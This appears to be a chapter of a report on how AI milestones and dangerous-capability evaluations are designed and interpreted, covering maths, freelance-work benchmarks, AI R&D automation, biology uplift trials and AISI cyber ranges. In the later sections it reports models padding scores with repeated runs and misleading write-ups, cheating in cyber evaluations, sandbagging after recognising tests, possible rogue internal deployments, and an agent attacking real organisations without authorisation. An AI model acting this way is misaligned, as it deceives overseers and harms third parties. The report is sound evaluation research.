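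A milestone is weaker evidence that AGI is near if it was likely to happen anyway. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AGI is near at 20%, and thinks machines would pass a certain test in 90% of the cases where AGI is near and 30% of the cases where it isn't. A pass should raise the forecaster's estimate to 43%. If the 30% were 80% instead, a pass should raise the estimate only to 22%.

### Choosing milestones by what they unlock

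Miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds first. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone apply the idea to AI. They start with a development that people want to be warned about, such as human-level AI, and ask experts which abilities would have to come first. The experts then draw a map, with an arrow from one ability to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because progress on it should soon lead to progress on several others.

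In their example for human-level AI, one such ability is flexible memory, which means storing knowledge so that the system can retrieve and update it later. Today's models have been weak at this, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Models have recently made progress on a related ability, learning from practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially when they played the same board game ten times. That is only one game, and improving over ten sessions is much less than learning a job over a year. By Cremer and Whittlestone's reasoning, though, this improvement deserves more attention than another high exam score.

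The method's weakness is that experts can draw the wrong arrows. Someone who thought research mathematics required lasting memory would have waited for better memory as the warning sign, but the mathematical results would have arrived first.

### Chess and the Turing test

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Chess was also a convenient test, because its rules are exact and nobody can win a long match by a fluke. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its programmers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. The milestone was clearly defined and had no easy shortcut, but chess was only a proxy for thinking, and Deep Blue's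 methods did not help computers to read a newspaper or recognise a cat.

Within chess, the result did predict what came next. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Now the person only hinders the computer. Cotra (2026) uses chess in *Six milestones for AI automation* as her example of a field where removing humans would improve the results.

Games have since become ordinary benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, and that few people treated this as a landmark.

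The Turing test had the opposite fault to chess, since it covers almost any subject but is easy to pass with tricks. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of questions. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman met that standard by convincing a third of the judges at an event in London. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and gaps in knowledge.

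In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more careful experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was which. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time without that role. The model's knowledge and reasoning were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how well it acted. Many people had once expected a machine that passed the test to be intelligent in every important sense. By the time one passed convincingly, hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots and knew their faults, and the result changed few minds about AGI.

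### From olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, whereas DeepMind's 2024 systems had worked in a formal language and taken up to three days on some problems.

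Optimists took this as a sign that general reasoning models would soon contribute to research. Sceptics pointed out that contest problems have known solutions and take hours, while research problems may take years and may have no solution. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results mean little without details of the test conditions, such as how many attempts a model had and who chose the answer to submit.

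An episode that October seemed to support the sceptics. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of those problems, replied that the model had found existing papers he didn't know about. The website listed a problem as "open" if Bloom had not seen a solution, so a good literature search was enough to "solve" one.

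The optimists were closer to the truth. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% did so in August, when 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of that rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI. The autumn's results are stronger evidence. AI-assisted work settled the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and in November it produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Both were among the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

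Solving a famous open problem is a very clear milestone. No answer can leak into the training data if nobody has one, and years of failed attempts rule out an easy trick. A solution is also good evidence of creativity, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't show how able the same system is elsewhere. Mathematicians can state the problem in a page, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, which suits reinforcement learning. An office job can't be described so briefly or checked so easily. Results differ even between mathematics and programming. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics tests, but its 164 on the software index was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

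A single proof also depends on which problem people happened to try. In September 2026 Epoch AI therefore announced a benchmark of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August. Bloom chose them, and AI systems must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Researchers can then compare success rates between models, although the benchmark will need new problems as the models solve the old ones.

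### Tests on paid work

The direct way to test whether AI can do people's jobs is to give it some of their work. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as video editing, architecture, product design and game development. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to about 29 hours and $630.

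An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. There is no partial credit, and the score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or six of 240 projects. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files, missing parts and videos far shorter than the brief required. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could shift a score near 41% by about six points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead of about 20 points is too large to be explained by chance.

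An agent's usefulness can change faster than its score. Suppose a client normally pays a freelancer $100 per project, and checking an AI's attempt costs $10. The client could try the AI first and hire the freelancer only if it fails. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, this would cost an average of $107.50 per project at a success rate of 2.5%, and about $69 at 41.3%. Trying the AI first saves money only if its success rate is above 10%, so in this example the agents became worth trying sometime in the middle of the year.

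The index leaves out jobs that consist of dealing with people, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, so its 41% figure can't be read as the share of all remote work that AI can do. The agent also can't ask the client what an unclear brief means, which makes some projects harder than they would be in practice.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers more ordinary office work. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a set of slides. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's version with a human one, without knowing which is which. The score counts how often they prefer the model's version or call it a tie.

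GPT-5 scored close to 40% on GDPval and under 2% on the Remote Labor Index in the same autumn. A model can look nearly equal to professionals or almost useless, depending on which paid work the testers choose. GDPval's tasks take a person about seven hours on average, come with the necessary background, and mostly end in a document or spreadsheet, which language models can produce easily. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects end in a video, a 3D model or a working game. The pass marks also differ, because a GDPval judge may prefer a well-written report that contains one serious error, while such an error can be enough for a client to reject a whole freelance project.

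Both tests compare single pieces of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested something closer to employment. They gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard expected of a colleague. The models had to find the relevant context themselves. In an earlier attempt in February, AI failed all of the tasks that a researcher took from his own job. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

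How much work a model saves depends on how its score is spread across the tasks, so that figure doesn't mean AI can do two-thirds of the job. A model that did seven of the eleven tasks perfectly and failed the other four completely would score about 64% and save the staff a lot of work. A model that did 65% of every task might save very little, since somebody would have to find and redo the missing third of each one. Epoch AI concluded that AI could "not yet" do its staff's jobs.

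### When AI does AI research

Many forecasters care more about AI research than about any other occupation, because an AI that could replace the researchers at an AI company might speed up the development of its own successors. But "automating AI research" is too vague to serve as a milestone. Cotra notes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the time someone expects it to take.

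She separates three stages by asking what would happen if the people or the machines disappeared:

- Adequacy: without people, research would slow down enormously but would not stop.
- Parity: losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people would.
- Supremacy: research would go faster without people.

AI reaches adequacy when it could make some research progress without people, and parity when it could make more progress alone than people could alone. A laboratory that makes 100 units of progress a year, but would make 40 without AI and 10 without people, has reached adequacy but not parity. In April 2026 Cotra thought AI had probably not reached even adequacy, and expected a company run by the agents available then to get stuck within weeks. She also noted that nobody would notice when AI reached adequacy, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely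 do it.

Since nobody will run that experiment, researchers must rely on indirect signs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Some track how far automation has gone and how fast AI is improving. Others track what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap could widen if agents produce more code and experiments than people can review, or narrow if AI helps with review. Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, and something other than automation could explain a change in any of the six below.

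| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | They rise | The test material leaked into training data |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more checking | The company has changed its priorities |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Money is short, or rivals have hired them |
| Use of compute | More goes to running models internally | Staff use costlier models for the same work |
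| Compute as a share of research spending | It rises | The company is planning larger training runs |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The list grows | Managers have become less careful |

They are more useful together. For example, a company that lets AI make more important decisions and also finds more defects in AI's work has reason to worry, even if neither change would be alarming alone.

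Tests are the easiest of these to run, but Chan and colleagues point out that they can show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether models can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later, when Anthropic's researchers still had plenty of work to do.

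Staff surveys also take little effort to run. In May 2026 METR reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

### How AI can lead a quarter of the work and still fail at invention

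In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations check figures like this one, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

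Epoch AI's test a month later gave a very different impression. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models each had to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. The baseline was a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

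GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower and seems to have come from techniques the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up reported an improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's barely did. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the paper, did better by partly reconstructing the published method but still fell short of the original result.

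The test is hard because Epoch AI chose a published success as the standard, and most ideas that human researchers try don't lead to a good paper either. If a human team had a one-in-ten chance of finding something as good with the same resources, two teams would both fail 81% of the time. Two failures therefore show that these models can't reliably invent methods of that quality, but not that they are worse than a typical researcher. The misleading write-ups may matter more in practice, because a person then has to check everything.

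The 26% and the 15% are compatible because they measure different things. Most research work involves tasks other than invention, such as writing code, running experiments and adjusting existing methods, and AI is much better at these. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that managed 15% in Epoch AI's test, had carried out the later training stages of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague request. In a test by Vals AI, models had 24 hours and one chip to write a program that compresses a body of text as far as possible. Claude Fable 5.2's program needed 1.2505 bits per byte, less than 1% more than a leading program written by a human expert. The task has well-known methods and an exact score, so the model can check immediately whether a change has helped.

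A company can also choose which work to give Claude, and will naturally choose work that Claude does well. Epoch AI chose its task without regard to what the models were good at. Anthropic's staff supervised Claude, while the models in Epoch AI's test had no human to correct a bad idea early on.

AI is also getting better at the judgement needed for invention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project that a person has framed is still easier than finding a project worth doing.

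AI's share of the work can also differ from its share of the progress. Suppose researchers do 100 units of work, and AI then adds 35 units of extra analysis that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now does 26% of the total without having replaced anybody. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this objection to all measures of the "fraction of work done by AIs", since having AI changes which work a company does. A post on the same blog argued that if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because much of the additional code would have little value.

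Other parts of the job then limit the gains. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. A discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, describes a milder version of this limit, in which a team can test product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with his assumptions about how far researchers can get around such limits.

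Anthropic's own view in August was consistent with this. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote a large majority of its code and that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR did not reach a firmer conclusion even though it had seen a private version of the report and other internal data. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

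### Does anything happen when AI reaches a milestone?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no capability threshold, including AGI, will have sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which everyone present at the explosion knew had worked, and which had immediate military importance. If a company announced AGI, other firms would still have to learn to use it, reorganise their work, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before the economy changed much. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. On this view, a government would learn more by following how people use AI than by waiting for AGI.

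Good evidence shows a gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They found that people use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that for most of those tasks, fewer than half of the workers doing them use it. Use varies a lot even among workers with nearly the same job, so the technology's abilities can't be the only limit.

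Robots are a more extreme case. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in restricted settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The first figure would therefore be a poor milestone for predicting when jobs will change.

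Adoption can also be fast. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI grew sixfold in four months. A mathematician can start using a new model in an afternoon, without new buildings, a retrained workforce or a regulator's permission. The delay that Kapoor and Narayanan describe depends on how much else has to change, so it should be long in hospitals and short in fields where people work alone on a computer.

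AI research is one of the fields where the delay between a capability appearing and its being used should be short, and the companies that build the models are the first to use them. If AI greatly accelerated research at two or three laboratories, more powerful systems could follow even if the rest of the economy adopted nothing. Some dangers need even fewer users. A single group could misuse a model for a cyber attack, and a model could cause harm inside the company that made it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge.

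Kapoor and Narayanan answer this too, arguing that danger depends on the power people give an AI system as well as on its ability. An agent that can't start new programs or reach the company's servers can't start a rogue deployment, however clever it is. But this is a reason to track both power and ability. Chan and colleagues' list of the actions AI may take without approval would show how much power a company has handed over, but only a test of the model can show what it could do with that power.

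## Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through a cyber attack or a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) listed abilities that developers should look for. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind then published one of the first suites of such tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The suite covered persuasion and deception, cyber security, self-proliferation (a model spreading to other computers and acquiring resources) and self-reasoning (a model working out facts about its own situation and acting on them).

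The Gemini 1.0 models the team tested showed early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. When a model couldn't finish a task, the team split the task into milestones and estimated how much expert help the model needed to get through them, so they could see progress before a model completed the whole task.

Developers now run broader sets of tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, covers seven areas, including biology and chemistry, uncontrolled AI research, and collusion between models. Specialist organisations build many of the hardest tests, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for cyber attacks and SecureBio for biology.

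### From a threat to a task

Test designers start with a harm and a person who might cause it. They list the steps that person would have to complete, identify the steps most likely to stop that person, and write tasks that require the same skills. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

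The choice of which steps to test matters a great deal. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and someone has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 2% chance of completing the fifth. Their chance of completing all five is about 0.1%. An AI that raised the chance for each of the four easier steps to 90% would bring the total to 1.3%, while one that raised only the hardest step to 50% would bring it to 3.1%. A test of only the easier steps would make the first AI look far more dangerous, even though the second raises the overall chance of success more.

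The hardest step also depends on who is attempting the project, so one test can't represent everyone who might try. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that a lone person mainly gains information and troubleshooting advice from AI, but still lacks expertise and practical skill. An organised group can do more with the same advice because it can pool its skills and equipment. A state may gain less in relative terms because it already employs experts, but even a small improvement could matter more there.

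### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known question set in biology. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports average scores of about 22% for experts and about 52% for frontier models.

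The experts' score looks low partly because the marking is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must identify all the correct ones. A modest advantage on single statements can therefore more than double the score. With six statements and independent errors, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time would score about 22%, while someone who is right 90% of the time would score about 53%.

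As early as 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. On the hardest test, which covers facts that only a handful of specialists know, the model scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5.

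Question sets are easy to repeat, but scores from different reports may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used only the 107 of 279 VCT questions that need no image, and TakeOverBench describes a version with 322. Refusals also distort scores. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its sets. A model that refuses 60% of the questions and gets half of the others right scores 20%. Counting only the questions it answers raises its score to 50%, but this can mislead too, because the refused questions may be harder.

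### Simulated tasks and expert red-teaming

In a simulated task, the model does the work instead of answering questions about it. SecureBio gives models biology projects that require planning and specialist software, and AISI tests their hacking on imitation company networks. Unlike question sets, such tests can show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes. Because they run entirely on computers, they suit hacking better than laboratory work.

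In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how much that help would matter. The specialists can ask follow-up questions and spot errors that would ruin a plan. In a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, but the models they used are long out of date.

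Anthropic distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capability, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, noted that the judgement depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run. These evaluations are slow to repeat, and a different panel might reach a different verdict.

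### Do novices do better with AI?

An uplift trial measures how much AI changes a person's performance. Researchers assign some people to use AI and others to use only the internet, then compare their results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the main studies. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest, conducted at the research group Active Site, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

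| Trial | Participants | Work | Effect of having AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed subjects related to weapons | No significant effect |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory tasks | No evidence of an effect |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory tasks | Better results, but too few people to be sure |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
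| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | No significant effect on finishing the main sequence |

Zhang and colleagues gave their novices up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 2.63 to 6.87 times. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not making full use of the answers they got. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

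Hong and colleagues had novices spend up to 39 four-hour sessions on hands-on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

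So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with no benefit or a substantial one, but probably not a fourfold one.

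The two trials' results are compatible, because a novice at a computer can copy a correct answer, but one at a lab bench also has to notice when cells look unhealthy. Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models also suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, which novices were poorly equipped to detect.

Multiples from different trials are hard to compare because the largest possible multiple depends on how many people succeed without help. AI can make success at most ten times as likely if 10% of people succeed without it, but at most twice as likely if 50% do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that results depend on the participants, the time allowed and the choice of tasks, and that people often rely on a trial without knowing where its assumptions fail.

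Uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model helps people do dangerous things, but they are slow. The Active Site trial scheduled almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. It ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, so they apply to models several generations behind those of late 2026.

### Cyber attack: from a weak network to a hardened one

AISI tests cyber capability on ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI, Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range.

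AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

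| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Weak | Strong, with automated protection on its computers |
| Way in | Designers planted a 32-step route | Designers planted none |
| Active human or AI defenders | None | None |
| Best results | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs (April) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 (December) |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence of reliability under these conditions. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

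*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models better initial access than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks, and the models had a narrow goal, administrator control of the research systems.

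Testing without safeguards is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, since someone who stole the model or a skilled user might get around them. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because a real security team might have noticed an intruder during a run that typically took many hours. But AISI also didn't test models with better supporting software, a larger budget or guidance from a human expert, any of which could have improved the results.

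GPT-6.2 Astra was still faster and cost less than GPT-6 Astra. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

Other tests of the same models found a smaller change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests in which models look for unreported flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular groups these tests by difficulty.

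| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On Zero Energy, the step from Sol to Astra looks like a change from failure to success, partly because a run counts only if the model reaches the final goal. Irregular's results show a large improvement with a clear limit. Both models did better on Irregular's "hard" challenges than on its "medium" ones, so human labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for AI.

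### How far ahead was Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, critics suspected that its cyber capabilities were exaggerated, partly because GPT-5.5 seemed to match it on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and combined about 15 cyber tests into one index, using a version of Epoch's ECI method. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

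The gap had been hidden because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the tests were nearly saturated.

Most of those tests measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in credits. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, which is heavily checked and which other AI tools had already searched.

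Defenders need to find flaws, while attackers need to find and exploit them. A model that improved only at exploitation would therefore help attackers more directly, although it would also help defenders check which reported flaws are real.

### Why a pass and a failure carry different weight

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Their test flags 80% of models that have it and 5% of models that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability, and the test would flag 240 of them. It would also flag 35 of the other 700. A flagged model therefore has an 87% chance of having the capability (240 out of 275).

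A model that fails the test still has about an 8% chance of having the capability, because 60 of the 725 models that fail are capable. That chance may be acceptable for a program that writes advertisements, but it is high for a model that might help to make a weapon, especially if developers release many models on the same evidence. If ten models failed independently, the chance that at least one had the capability would be about 58%.

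Poor testing weakens a failure much more than a pass, as the same calculation shows for tests that catch different shares of capable models.

| Capable models that the test catches | Chance of capability after a pass | Chance of capability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89% | 2% |
| 80% | 87% | 8% |
| 40% | 77% | 21% |
| 20% | 63% | 27% |

If a model fails the weakest test, the estimated chance that it has the capability falls only from 30% to 27%, so the failure is very weak evidence of safety. Repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. Two independent failures on the 80% test would reduce the chance of capability to about 2%, but a model that failed because it lacked a necessary tool would fail again for the same reason.

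Passes can also mislead, because models can cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If cheating raised the share of incapable models that pass from 5% to 30%, a pass on the 80% test would mean only a 53% chance of capability. Evaluators can often correct for cheating by reading the record of what the model did, but it is much harder to tell from the record of a failure whether a better set-up would have worked.

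### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability, and the compute budget is a large part of it. AISI found that giving agents more compute changes their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast frontier AI appears to improve.

AISI's own figures suggest how much a token limit could affect results. In February 2026 it estimated that models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The February estimate allowed models 2.5 million tokens per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. That limit would have ended a typical run about 3% of the way through, and AISI might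 have recorded a failure.

A model can also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. To do so, it first has to recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI ran an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide from it where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and worked out some of the institute's recent research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6's dip in one set of biology results came from the model recognising the test rather than from a lack of ability.

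Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is deliberately underperforming, and a poor result can have many other causes. Evaluators can check by briefly training the model on a few correct answers. So little training is unlikely to teach a difficult skill, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had it. Outside evaluators often don't get the access needed to train the model.

Better elicitation also carries risk because testers give a powerful model more tools and time. During what AISI describes as a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack in that incident, and has since changed the security of its test environment.

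### When the scale runs out

The highest achievable score on a dangerous-capability test can be well below 100%. ExploitGym, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, contains 898 real flaws, but its designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. If the true figure is 65%, a model that solves half of the test has solved 77% of the solvable flaws, and its score can rise by only 15 more percentage points rather than 50.

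Saturation is a particular problem when a company wants to show that a model is safe. While models failed at The Last Ones, a developer could argue that they couldn't take over even a weak network. That argument held only until April, and the same argument about a hardened network held only until December. The next test needs to be harder, with active defenders and a realistic mix of old and new systems, and it will cost more to build and check.

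The delay in publishing results also matters. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, based on automated tests and expert assessment, rated it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability (*Safety overview*, 2026). The public saw AISI's Zero Energy result almost three months later, when OpenAI already had a faster and cheaper model.

### From a test result to real harm

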